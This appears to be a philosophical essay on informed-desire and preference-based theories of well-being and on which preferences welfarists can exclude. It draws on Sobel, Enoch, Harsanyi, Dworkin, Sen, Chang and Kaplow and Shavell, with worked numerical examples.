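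The two formulas can also disagree about Ana. Fully informed Ana knows what the new job is like, so she doesn't need a trial month. As an advisor, she might still want the real Ana to have one to find out what the job is like.

The advisor formula has its own problem, because it depends on how the informed person feels about the uninformed one. Griffin's advisor might despise his ignorance and want him to have the caviar anyway. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the formula circular, because a benevolent advisor wants what is good for Griffin, and the formula was supposed to define what is good for him.

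### The man who counts grass

Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he can know that nobody else is interested and that the totals are useless, reason without error, and still want to count, so his desire passes Brandt's test. The encyclopedia concludes that surviving the test isn't enough to make a desire's fulfilment good for someone. *The Elements of Well-Being* groups grass-counting with wanting a saucer of mud, and reports the common intuition that fulfilling such desires is no benefit in itself.

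Vividly imagining friendship or research might make the man lose interest in grass, as an informed-desire theorist may hope, but Heathwood doesn't see why this must happen in every case. Someone who insists that it must is probably assuming that full information removes desires for things that aren't worth having, which would mean relying on an objective list without admitting it.

The grass-counter is a harder case than the monk if he has had close friends and interesting work, enjoyed both, and still prefers counting. A welfarist who rejects objective goods then has no grounds for saying he is mistaken about his own good. She can say his hobby is pointless or his talents could help other people, but she must accept that counting grass is good for him. This is easier to believe if counting delights him than if he counts without enthusiasm, like Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees.

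### Could anyone know all her possible lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach unworkable. His main argument, as crazy88 and the co-author set it out, rests on two claims:

- There are lives that nobody can evaluate without having lived them.
- Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

If both are true, the informed self can't learn about her possible lives by living them one after another. Suppose Ana could have been devout from childhood or a lifelong atheist. After living forty years as an atheist, she can't experience the devout life as someone who had never doubted would. Sobel's own example is that a person who has already tried out many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a first kiss.

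Sobel therefore considers an informed self who forgets each life before she starts the next and gets all her memories back at the end, but he doesn't think this helps. Remembering a devout life along with many others may be very different from living it, and she would judge it from the point of view she has after her memories return. The process might also drive her insane. Or she might decide, having known far better lives, that her ordinary self would be better off dead, much as we might feel about our own lives if an accident left us with severe mental damage.

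The worries about madness and despair seem less serious than the worry about memory. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's notes on Sobel's paper, dismisses them as anthropomorphism because they assume that an ideal judge would have ordinary human weaknesses. One could stipulate that the informed self stays sane. But crazy88 and the co-author reply that any version of Ana similar enough to speak for her might be unable to stay sane through the process.

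Another response is to deny that one has to live a life to judge it. According to the notes, Anton Tupa argued in a 2006 doctoral thesis that knowing facts about a life can be enough. This is plausible for the monk, who could learn a lot about gardening by talking to gardeners. It is less plausible for lives that would change what a person cares about, because she would have to judge them by her current concerns.

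Sobel also points out that people change, so each of us has many informed selves. Ana at 30 and Ana at 60 might disagree about the promotion even if both knew everything about it. Choosing one age as authoritative seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to weigh one against the other. Crazy88 and the co-author are interested in extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. They suggest simulating several informed versions of a person and letting these versions vote and bargain. They think this parliament could help find out what is good for someone, even if it can't define what is good for them.

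Information raises a similar problem even at a single age. Loeb worries that judgements of a person's good may keep changing as more information comes in. Limiting the information to what scientists know today wouldn't help, since a person's good would then depend on the century in which she lives.

The order in which a person learns the facts may also affect what she wants. Suppose Ana first watches a manager save a colleague's career and then reads a year of complaints from staff. She might see the complaints as a downside of worthwhile work. If she had read them first, she might have seen the good deed as a rare exception. Her preferences might therefore differ even though she would know the same facts either way. An informed self who had to live through just ten possible lives could do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. If different orders lead to different preferences, there is no single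 answer to what a person would want if fully informed.

A reader of the notes suggests that when a person's informed versions disagree about two lives, neither life is better for her. One could say the same when different orders lead to different preferences. This is reasonable for a definition of well-being, because some lives may be impossible to rank. It is less helpful to someone who has to put numbers into a social welfare function, and the gaps in the ranking would probably appear in the choices that change people most.

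### Would the informed person still speak for me?

Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that if someone could know all her possible lives, what she then wanted might have too little to do with the less informed self she was advising.

As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, the argument starts from the claim that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. But to understand all her options, her fully informed advisor may need emotional capacities that she lacks. For example, a woman with no empathy might freely point out her friends' faults. Her advisor can't fully understand the effects without feeling some of the friends' discomfort, and may therefore want her to be more tactful. The woman may not care what such an advisor wants. Norlin compares her to a man who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed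 version of himself wants him to order a chocolate pie.

Loeb, quoted in Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), makes a similar complaint. He finds it hard to see how a person's good could depend on the motivations of someone so different from her, even when those motivations are on her behalf.

Rosati also doubts that such an advisor could exist. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity, someone would have to adapt so completely to each that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine.

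Rosati's objections are strongest when "full information" means everything there is to know. Norlin thinks she might accept a theory that requires only the information a person is capable of knowing. Rosati writes of ordinary good conditions, in which someone isn't distressed and is aware of the information available. Ana could spend a week with the present manager and still be recognisably Ana, with the same ambition and the same dislike of meetings. It would be odd for her to see her opinion at the end of that week as a stranger's.

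Setting the standard lower raises the question of how much information is enough. If the monk only has to know what people inside the monastery can tell him, he may already count as informed, and then the theory can't explain why he might be better off elsewhere.

### Why correct desires at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that desires make things good would want to correct those desires. As Sobel sets out the argument, it makes sense to check your watch's battery if you want to know the time, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and you would have no such reason to check the battery.

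Enoch thinks desires are like this. If there is already a fact about whether the promotion is good for Ana, better information may help her desires match that fact. But then her desires don't make the promotion good or bad for her. If her desires do make it good or bad, it isn't clear what is wrong with the ones she actually has. Enoch concludes that desire theorists have a natural reason to count actual desires, which gives implausible results, but no good reason to count informed desires, which gives better ones.

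Sobel replies that information helps people track an independent fact, but that this fact is what an option is like, not how good it is. He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clear the person's palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. The tester can do this without any view about which flavour the person ought to prefer.

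Sobel then argues that a desire based on a false picture isn't really a desire for the thing itself. Ana wants the job as she imagines it, but no such job is on offer. If what matters is whether she gets what she wants, it makes sense to ask what she wants when she has the actual job in mind.

One might object that the taster was already looking for enjoyment, so the test only tells her how to get it, and a hedonist could run the same test. Sobel accepts that the example doesn't support a desire theory. He says it shows only that one can design such a procedure without rigging it to reach a preferred answer. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to base it on a fully informed person, since people often complain that nobody can know what such a person would want.

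This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it makes Sobel's own earlier objections more pressing. He accepts that this justification for correcting desires weakens to the extent that the correction can't provide the perfect forecast, and in 1994 he had argued that nobody could have such a forecast for every possible life. His reply therefore gives a better reason for telling Ana what the job involves than for consulting a version of her who has lived through everything.

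### Keeping the desires people have

The other way out of Enoch's dilemma is to show that actual desires don't give such implausible results. Murphy (1999) notes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most desire theorists had come to agree that only idealised desires count, but he defends the simple theory, which counts actual desires.

According to Heathwood, Murphy thinks that there are no instrumental desires, meaning desires for something only as a means. If he is right, Loeb's thirsty man never wanted to drink the contents of the glass. He wanted to quench his thirst and falsely believed that drinking would do it. Drinking the poison satisfies none of his desires, so the simple theory doesn't imply that it benefits him, and there is no need to ask what he would want if he knew more.

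The monk's case is different because he now has no desire that gardening would satisfy, though he might acquire some. If he came to love the work, the simple theory would count all the desires he satisfied as a gardener, and the total might be much higher than if he stayed in the monastery. An official could ask former monks what they came to want after they left, which is far easier than working out what a monk with a perfect forecast would want today.

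The simple theory is easier to apply than the informed-desire theory, but it gives worse results in at least one important case. Because it adds up desires, it counts Parfit's addict as better off, although he would reject that life if he understood it.

Murphy also allows that a theory that requires less information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Economists who try to correct people's preferences have to require less anyway, since they can't consult anyone who has lived every life.

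### Purifying preferences

Thoma (2020) describes why economists need to correct preferences. Behavioural economists have found plenty of evidence that people choose inconsistently, and that their choices change with seemingly irrelevant features of the situation. Suppose a man in a canteen takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. An economist who treated every choice as showing what is better for him would have to say both that cake is better for him than fruit and that fruit is better for him than cake.

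Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would prefer if they didn't make errors, and use those preferences to measure welfare. This is called preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler wrote in 2003 about the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that economists who purify preferences implicitly assume that a rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell, and that removing the errors caused by the shell would reveal what the agent wants. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to Hausman, they say there is no general reason to think that such inner agents exist.

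The man in the canteen may know everything about the cake and the fruit that could affect his choice, yet have had no preference between them until he reached the counter, where the position of the food decided his choice. If so, correction won't reveal his true preference, because he doesn't have one.

Sobel doubts that a person could acquire enough information to compare all her possible lives. Infante and colleagues go further and doubt that she would have consistent preferences even about a choice as simple as what to eat for lunch.

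*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a way to purify preferences without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences fit together. An economist can require preferences to be consistent without describing the mental process that produced them, just as a teacher can check a proof for contradictions without knowing how the student thought of it.

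### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli similarly defends the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, even if they don't know everything and aren't perfectly consistent. He rejects actual preferences because they often rest on mistakes, and he calls the ideal preferences of a fully informed person "untenable" as a standard.

To show that this needs no inner agent, he uses a method that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009. Under this method, one option is unambiguously better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on something that has no bearing on her welfare, such as which item is at the front of the counter, the economist leaves open which is better for her. But the economist can set aside a choice that was demonstrably a mistake, for example if the man took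 the cake because he misread a label in front of him and would otherwise have taken the fruit.

This answers Infante and colleagues well, because it relies only on choices and on evidence of error. But it avoids assuming a hidden preference in the canteen case by leaving open which option is better for the person.

Fumagalli's second target is the claim that economists can't reconstruct informed preferences, which Sugden calls "a mirage". Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, and will pay 10p each time to swap a drink for one she prefers. If she starts with water, she pays for coffee, then for tea, then for water again. She ends up where she started and has lost 30p. An economist could make her preferences consistent in three ways:

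| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Water over tea | Tea, coffee, water |
| Tea over coffee | Coffee, water, tea |
| Coffee over water | Water, tea, coffee |

Each order removes the problem, so consistency gives no reason to choose one over another. Fumagalli replies that people are rarely so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing from their consistent choices. He cites experiments in which people who noticed that their choices formed a circle were willing to change them. Economists can also ask factual questions to check whether people understand their options, and track their eye movements to see whether they have looked at every option.

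Fumagalli proposes using a range when a person's answers still depend on how the question is worded. Suppose Ana would pay between £450 and £600 a year for a quieter street, depending on the wording, and her neighbour between £200 and £300. Together they would pay between £650 and £900. A scheme that costs £600 a year passes on any wording, and one that costs £1,000 fails. But if a scheme costs £800, the official still doesn't know whether to approve it.

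Fumagalli then answers a third objection, that satisfying even well-informed preferences isn't what makes a person better off. He replies that an informed-preference theorist can allow that other things, such as a feeling of satisfaction, are also good for people, provided this is because of their link to informed preferences. He adds that many cases aren't controversial and that every theory of welfare has some that are. This shows that the theory is no worse off than its rivals, but gives no positive reason to accept the theory.

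The remaining two objections concern preferences themselves. Some critics complain that economists use the word "preference" for both patterns of choice and states of mind. Fumagalli thinks different meanings can suit different purposes. Others want to replace preferences with the more basic desires behind them, or with brain measurements. Fumagalli answers that theorists disagree just as much about desires, which can also be vague, and that similar brain processes can lead to choices with very different effects on welfare. These replies are reasonable, but economists still have to say which meaning they intend in each case.

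Much of the defence depends on the claim that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to give people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". That claim is hard to use as evidence. If welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences, the claim is true almost by definition. If the payoffs are something else, such as money or health, we need another account of welfare to explain why they matter. People's willingness to correct their own choices gives him a better argument, because it appeals to standards they themselves accept.

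Fumagalli also makes a reply that a welfarist without objective goods can't use. Critics say that the right way to weigh a choice's costs and benefits is unavoidably subjective, so no outsider can reconstruct it. He answers that the objection seems to assume that only a person's own attitudes determine how well off she is, and he points to philosophers who reject that view. A welfarist who accepts that view has to get the weights from the person herself.

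Fumagalli has therefore given a defensible definition of welfare for people who already find informed preferences plausible, and a partial measure of it. The measure works best where people understand what they are choosing and would choose the same thing however it was described. In other cases it gives a range or no answer, and someone has to decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli accepts that this amount may vary between people and between choices, and that judgements about welfare usually depend on assumptions about value.

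Ana's employer could let her do the new job for a month and then ask her again. If she turned it down no matter how the employer described it, an economist would have good evidence that the job was wrong for her, without needing to know what a fully informed Ana would prefer. But suppose she accepted when the job was described as "leading a team" and declined when it was described as "answering for twelve people's mistakes." Both descriptions are accurate, and after a month she would know that, so more information about the job would not tell the economist which answer to use.

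## Which preferences can be left out without appeal to objective goods or rights?

More information about the job doesn't settle which of Ana's answers the economist should use, and well-informed people can still have cruel preferences. A man who likes to see others suffer may enjoy it more because he knows exactly how much they suffer. Information also does little to change the preferences of someone who has learned to expect nothing. A woman who has been poor all her life may ask for no improvement, even though she has no false beliefs about her situation.

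If a welfarist counts every preference, the man's cruelty becomes a reason to hurt people, and the woman's resignation makes her look well off. A welfarist who leaves these preferences out has to say why. One who rejects objective goods and natural rights can't give the obvious reasons, which are that cruelty is bad for the person who enjoys it, that health is good even for people who don't ask for it, and that victims have a right to be left alone.

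Replacing people's actual preferences with improved ones is sometimes called laundering. Kreitner's *Anti-preferences* gives three examples of why a person's actual preferences may not reflect her well-being: she has bad information, she isn't thinking of her own interests, or what she wants is evil or antisocial. An official can correct bad information without judging what people want, but the other two cases are harder. A filter on preferences is neutral, in the relevant sense, if an official can apply it by looking only at people's beliefs and feelings, how they came to want something, and whose life it concerns, without first deciding that what they want is bad or that someone has a right against it.

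### A thousand onlookers

Suppose that 1,000 people would each gain 0.1 units of well-being from watching a public beating, and that the victim would lose 50. The total changes by

1,000 × 0.1 − 50 = +50

so a utilitarian who counts every preference has to approve of the beating. Adding square roots instead doesn't save the victim. If everyone starts at 100, the onlookers' square roots rise by about 5 in total, while the victim's falls from 10 to 7.07, a loss of only 2.93. A rule that gave absolute priority to the worst-off person would forbid the beating. But it would also forbid a bus route that saved thousands of people an hour a day if it left one resident as badly off as the victim.

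Harsanyi would give the onlookers' pleasure no weight. He excludes "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even if they survive full information and careful reasoning. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige me to help him hurt another out of malice. He excludes the hostile part of a sadist's personality from the moral community, though the sadist remains a member. With the onlookers' gains set to zero, the beating scores −50.

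Excluding the sadists' preferences gives the right answer, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. With one sadist and one victim, ordinary sympathy for both usually favours the victim, because he has more to lose. The exclusion changes the result only when the sadists would gain more in total than the victim would lose. In that case, someone who sympathised equally with all 1,001 people would seem to have a reason to allow the beating. Refusing anyway treats the victim as having a claim that other people's gains can't outweigh, which is very close to what Dworkin meant by a right.

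Suppose a new bus route raises the welfare of 1,000 passengers by 0.1 each and lowers one resident's by 50. The numbers are the same as for the beating, so a strict welfarist must treat the two alike. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, a reply to Kaplow and Shavell, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) explains that a welfarist theory has to ignore where people's utility comes from. Harsanyi could answer that the onlookers don't really benefit from the beating, but it is hard to see how he could defend this without an objective standard, since they want the beating, enjoy it and are under no illusion about it.

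Harsanyi admits that nobody has supplied a clear test for which interests are illegitimate, and says that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward. Such a test matters because his own list of illegitimate interests includes resentment. An underpaid worker who resents her employer may be responding to real mistreatment, and an official who ignored her resentment would lose useful evidence of it.

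He also notes that J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other people are in torment, and is delighted. He thought this universe was better than one whose inhabitant has the same belief and is miserable about it, since nobody is being tormented in either. If Smart was right, sadism is wrong only because of what it does to victims, which the −50 already includes.

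Excluding a preference can even help the person who has it. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, point out that a sadist looks worse off if his main pleasure doesn't count. Suppose his well-being is 60, of which 20 comes from cruelty. A planner who excludes that 20 and wants everyone at 60 counts him at 40, so she gives him more resources, which he may spend on cruelty.

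A welfarist can reply to the onlookers neutrally by comparing the beating with every other way of entertaining them. If a football match would also give each of them 0.1, it scores +100 and nobody gets hurt. She can add that indulging cruel tastes tends to spread them. Kaplow and Shavell think the widespread dislike of sadism is useful because it helps to socialise people and discourages them from acting on such desires. These considerations would settle most real cases, but if only a beating would entertain the onlookers and it had no bad side effects, a strict welfarist would have to accept it.

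### Preferences about other people's lives

In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. He thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences. If a racist wants a scarce medicine to go to a white patient and not to a black patient who needs it more, his wish shouldn't affect who gets it.

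External preferences can be kind as well as cruel. Suppose 10 residents of a town want a pool to swim in, 12 want a theatre, and 5 who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If all these preferences are equally strong and all count, the pool wins by 15 to 12. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 12 to 10. Dworkin called counting the admirers' preferences a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own.

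The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this isn't double counting. He seems to be right about the arithmetic, since each of the 27 residents counts once. Dworkin's deeper complaint is that what a person gets shouldn't depend on how much other people like or respect her. Many of us would agree, but that is a principle about treating people as equals, and Dworkin used it to argue for rights.

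Chang's *A liberal theory of social welfare* draws on Dworkin to argue that a liberal should leave racist and malicious preferences out of social welfare. Kaplow and Shavell question what counts as an external preference. If it is any preference about other people, an official would have to ignore the enjoyment of opera, sport and conversation, as well as love for one's children and concern for people in distress. If only some of these preferences are excluded, someone has to choose which. They say that Chang at one point relies on whether a preference is "intrinsically immoral", which is what the filter was supposed to identify, and that he would count personal preferences based on external ones. If so, a sadist's preference would be excluded if he thinks his victims are political inferiors but counted if he simply enjoys their pain.

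A welfarist can exclude some of these preferences without judging whether they are good. When she measures Parfit's well-being, she can ignore his wish for the stranger on the train to recover, because it isn't about his own life and he never learns whether the stranger recovers. She can also ignore a racist's mere opinion about who should get the medicine, because she already counts the well-being of the patient he favours.

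But this filter doesn't remove people's feelings. If the racist would be upset to learn who got the medicine, his distress is part of how his life is going. So the filter is neutral, but it removes much less than Dworkin wanted.

### A taste for fairness

Kaplow and Shavell accept this consequence. They count a taste for seeing criminals punished in the same way as a taste for art or wine. Its weight depends on how much people actually care about it, not on how much they ought to care or would care after studying moral philosophy. Similarly, someone might love abstract art if she had the right training, but without it, a three-hour lecture on an obscure modern artist will still bore her.

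Kaplow and Shavell allow one correction to preferences, for mistakes. Just after a terrible crime, for example, a crowd may want to lynch the suspect because people feel that justice requires an immediate response, but the same people might deeply regret it once they had calmed down. Kaplow and Shavell would therefore not take the crowd's demand at face value. This correction doesn't appeal to objective goods or rights, because it depends on what these people would later feel. But it protects the suspect only if they would regret the lynching, and crowds don't always regret what they do.

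Lewis Kornhauser objected that a belief about justice is a judgement, not a taste like a liking for vanilla. Kaplow and Shavell answered that if a person has no underlying desire or feeling about fairness, her view is an opinion on policy and not part of her well-being. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it has the odd result that a calm judge's considered view of punishment counts for nothing in the calculation, while a neighbour's fury about a sentence counts for a great deal.

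Counting tastes at their actual strength also gives weight to prejudice. Suppose 900 residents would each lose 1 unit of welfare if families of another race moved into their district, and 100 members of those families would each gain 5. The total change is −900 + 500 = −400, so keeping the families out counts as better. An official could check whether the residents are wrong about their new neighbours, and whether their dislike would fade after a year of living next to them. Both questions are neutral, and the answers will often reverse the result. But if the dislike is well informed and permanent, she has no neutral reason left to ignore it.

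### Preferences that have adapted

Resignation raises the opposite problem, because a resigned person seems to want too little. The social theorist Jon Elster named the phenomenon after the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. On Elster's account, an adaptive preference results from a process that weakens a person's desire for what she can't have without her noticing. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what is possible, as the Stoics recommended.

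Amartya Sen thought that adaptation made both pleasure and desire unreliable measures of well-being. He wrote of beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who come to take pleasure in small mercies because they couldn't otherwise bear their lives. He also cited a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine, in which far fewer widows than widowers said they were in poor health, although he believed widows were the more deprived group. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and didn't consider their condition unhealthy until a government programme taught them about it. Another woman she met, Vasanti, had stayed for years with a violent husband and regarded the violence as painful but part of a woman's lot.

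This distorts a welfarist's calculation. Suppose there is enough money for one water pump. Each household's preference for the pump has a strength of 8 in a prosperous village that already has one, and 2 in a village that has never had clean water. If the villages have the same number of households, the prosperous village gets the pump.

Elster's definition is attractive to a welfarist because it concerns how a preference arose, not what it is for. It also provides a test. Suppose a woman prefers the country while she lives there and the city after she moves. If she moves back and prefers the country again, her preferences are probably just following her circumstances. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something about it. An official can apply this test without judging whether cities are better than villages.

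Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also excludes some preferences because of their origin. He calls a preference spurious if it comes from a compulsion, as when a neurotic washes his hands dozens of times a day, or from self-deception, as when people persuade themselves that they like whatever is fashionable. The fox's preference fits the description of self-deception quite well.

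However, such filters pick out the wrong preferences. A runner who unconsciously loses interest in marathons as her knees get worse may be as much like the fox as a labourer who stops hoping for a better wage, but few would say that an official should disregard her new enthusiasm for swimming. Elster's definition doesn't apply to a very poor woman who deliberately lowered her hopes after an accurate look at her prospects, but Sen would worry about her just as much. The worry seems to be that she is hungry and ill, however she came to accept it. Sen and Nussbaum themselves judged how well people are doing partly by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, and not only by what they want.

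Filtering preferences by origin can also justify ignoring the village's low demand for a pump without giving an official a number to use instead. For that, she needs evidence of what the villagers would want if they had lived with clean water. She could ask people in similar villages that got a pump ten years ago whether they would give it up. If nearly all of them refuse, that is strong evidence in favour of the pump, and it comes entirely from people's own attitudes. This approach also avoids telling poor people that their preferences don't count because of how they have lived.

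The evidence is weaker for changes that affect what people care about. People who leave a strict religious community may be glad they left, and those who stay may be glad they stayed, but each group may have adapted to the life it has. The welfarist again faces the difficulties that Sobel raised about comparing lives.

### Prude, Lewd and the book

The most famous argument about preferences over how other people live is Sen's from 1970, and it doesn't depend on anyone being cruel or resigned. Sen imagined two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (p), Lewd reads it (l), or nobody does (o).

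| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it (o) | Prude reads it (p) | Lewd reads it (l) |
| Lewd | Prude reads it (p) | Lewd reads it (l) | Nobody reads it (o) |

In Sen's example, Prude would prefer that nobody read a certain book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more. Sen combined the Pareto principle with a liberal principle that each person may decide whether he himself reads the book.

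1. Between o and p, the only question is whether Prude reads the book. He would rather not, so o is better than p.
2. Between l and o, the only question is whether Lewd reads it. He wants to, so l is better than o.
3. Both of them prefer p to l, so p is better than l.

So p is better than l, l is better than o, and o is better than p. Whichever outcome society chooses, another is better. Chang quotes Sen's conclusion that this shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule."

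A welfarist who recognizes no rights avoids the cycle because she rejects its first two steps and ranks the outcomes only by people's well-being. Suppose Prude's well-being is 10 at o, 6 at p and 0 at l, and Lewd's is 10 at p, 6 at l and 0 at o. The totals are 16 for p, 10 for o and 6 for l, so she gives the book to Prude, who doesn't want to read it, rather than to Lewd, who does. Any social welfare function that rises with each person's well-being will also rank p above l.

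She could avoid this by counting only their personal preferences. Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so l comes out best, which is also what would happen if each man chose his own reading. But both men prefer p to l. She can say that p doesn't make either of them better off in the sense she cares about, since the preferences that favour it are about the other man's reading. This is consistent, but hard to believe if Lewd would really be happier under p and Prude really less upset.

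Harsanyi suggests a way to reach the liberal result without a filter. He argues that people value free personal choice for its own sake, and that a utilitarian should add a procedural utility, V, to the value of outcomes they choose freely. He had in mind people whose morality leaves them no time to read for fun, but the same reasoning applies to officials who hand out books. If Prude and Lewd choose for themselves, the result is l, with a total of 6. Assigning the book to Prude gives a total of 16, so leaving them alone is at least as good if their freedom is worth at least 10 to them (V ≥ 10). Whether it is worth that much is a fact about them, so this reply is neutral, but it gives less protection to people who don't care much about choosing.

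### Rights that people can waive

Chang keeps the rights but lets people give them up. He starts from a theory he calls liberal consequentialism, which ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy everyone's personal preferences, and which ranks l highest. Each person has a right to the highest-ranked outcome, but if everyone prefers something else, they can all waive their rights. Prude and Lewd both prefer p to l, so they agree on p, and the Pareto principle holds.

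Surprisingly, the solution makes the ranking of two outcomes depend on whether a third is available, even though nobody would choose the third. If Lewd can read the book, p is better than o. But if the only copy is in a language that Lewd can't read, l is impossible. Prude then has no reason to waive his right not to read the book, and o is better than p.

Kaplow and Shavell call this position absurd and give an example with three regimes. In regime A, Bill is rich and unpleasant, everyone else is close to starvation, and nobody's rights are violated. In B, a trivial violation of Bill's rights costs him a cent, and everyone else is much better off. In C, nobody's rights are violated and the others do better than in A, but everyone, including Bill, is worse off than in B. They argue that Chang must prefer A to B because of Bill's right, C to A because of overall welfare, and B to C because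 of the Pareto principle. If A and B are the only options, he chooses A, but if C is also available, he chooses B.

Chang replies that this is a straw man, since no reasonable theory of fairness would let Bill veto relief for starving people. That deals with the example but not with its structure, which he accepts. He leaves readers to decide whether it is absurd for the availability of a third option to matter. It seems sensible in the case of the book, where Prude agrees to read it because Lewd otherwise would, much as a tenant might accept a higher rent because her landlord could let the flat to someone else. But this dependence on a third option is harder to accept in an account of which outcome is morally better than in an account of which one people would agree on.

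A welfarist who rejects rights can't use Chang's theory to filter preferences, because it depends on rights and on where people's utility comes from. But the theory shows that someone who believes in rights can avoid ever choosing an outcome that is worse for everyone, if she accepts rankings that depend on the options available. Chang adds that, in practice, his modified theory would almost always lead to the same choices as the unmodified one.

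### The case for objective goods and rights

An objective list theorist can say that these difficulties all have one cause. The neutral filters don't exclude the sadist's pleasure and fail to identify what the malnourished women need, because in both cases the problem is what people want. If cruelty benefits no one and health benefits everyone, both cases are easy to resolve.

The usual complaint about such lists is that nobody can explain what belongs on them. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, offers a test. Something belongs on the list if it is desirable, which requires all of the following:

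- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who have it are glad of it, even if they didn't want it before.
- The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
- People who haven't noticed how it benefits them can come to appreciate it.
- People miss it badly when they lose it, even if they took it for granted.

Health and freedom meet these conditions, but revenge and power over others don't. The satisfaction of revenge is brief, and people who oppress others lose the chance of real friendship and love. Reichlin also doubts that pleasure by itself belongs on the list, since it seldom lasts.

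This answer is better than most, but it seems to rely partly on the word "reasonable". Reichlin says that most reasonable people wouldn't count revenge as a lasting improvement in their lives. But some people treasure it for decades, and many slave-owners had devoted friends. If a list theorist excludes these people as unreasonable, he is using a standard that isn't among the five conditions.

A welfarist could also accept all five of Reichlin's conditions and draw a different conclusion. The conditions are facts about what people want, enjoy and miss. Harsanyi appeals to similar facts against Scanlon when he argues, as other desire theorists do, that friendship is good for people because nearly all of them want it. Reichlin's and Harsanyi's views differ on exceptions, such as a hermit who has tried friendship several times, got nothing from it and never missed it. Reichlin's conditions are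 about most people, so friendship stays on the list and counts as good for the hermit too. Harsanyi can say that friendship isn't good for the hermit, which seems more plausible.

Critics direct the charge of élitism at exceptions like the hermit. Kreitner writes that objective lists often seem to impose their authors' vision of the good life. Harsanyi's version of the complaint doesn't depend on force. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history because it interests him more. An observer could show that Peter has misjudged his talents or his chances of finding a job. But if she says that mathematics is simply more valuable, and Peter doesn't care about that standard, Harsanyi can't see what argument she could give him. This is a serious challenge to list theorists, though they can ask what argument shows that satisfying Peter's preferences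 is good for him.

Hybrid theories are meant to keep what is attractive about both views. Parfit suggested that what is good for someone might be to have things like knowledge, love and beauty in her life while strongly wanting them. On this view the hermit gains nothing from friends, because he doesn't want them, and the onlookers gain nothing from the beating, because cruelty isn't worth wanting. But a hybrid theory still needs a list of objective goods, so a welfarist who does without them can't use it. It also handles the case of resigned people less well than one might expect, since it implies that an education won't benefit a woman until she comes to value it.

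Kreitner's looser proposal is to keep all three kinds of theory and give each more weight in the contexts that suit it. He admits that identifying those contexts is much harder than making the proposal. An official would need a reason to judge water supplies by health and concerts by enjoyment, and that reason would probably be a view about what matters.

The rights theorist has a separate argument, which may be the most serious one against Kaplow and Shavell. Richard Fallon, a legal scholar, objected to their book that people value some things above their own well-being. A whistleblower may ruin her career to expose a fraud and think it was worth it, without thinking it was good for her. Kaplow and Shavell base the moral force of welfarism on "what matters to individuals". Exposing the fraud matters most to her, and she would be appalled if an official kept it quiet for the sake of her well-being.

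Kaplow and Shavell could say that her well-being includes everything she values, so exposing the fraud made her better off. Then she made no sacrifice, which is hard to believe, for the reasons Overvold gave. Or they could say, as they do about calm opinions on fairness, that some of what people care about isn't part of their well-being. Then a policy based only on well-being will sometimes ignore what matters most to the people it affects. A welfarist can reply that officials have to consider everyone and can't act on each person's ideals, many of which conflict. That is a good practical reason for officials to concentrate on well-being, but it differs from Kaplow and Shavell's argument.

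### Rules that protect people

A welfarist can reach many of the rights theorist's conclusions indirectly, by asking which rules would make people best off. Harsanyi defends this approach, called rule utilitarianism, with the example of promises. Someone who judges each act separately will break a promise whenever doing so is slightly better overall. If everyone knew this, promises would be much less useful, because nobody could rely on them when making plans. A rule that allows only rare exceptions does more good, and Harsanyi thinks the same reasoning supports a network of rights that officials shouldn't infringe for immediate gains.

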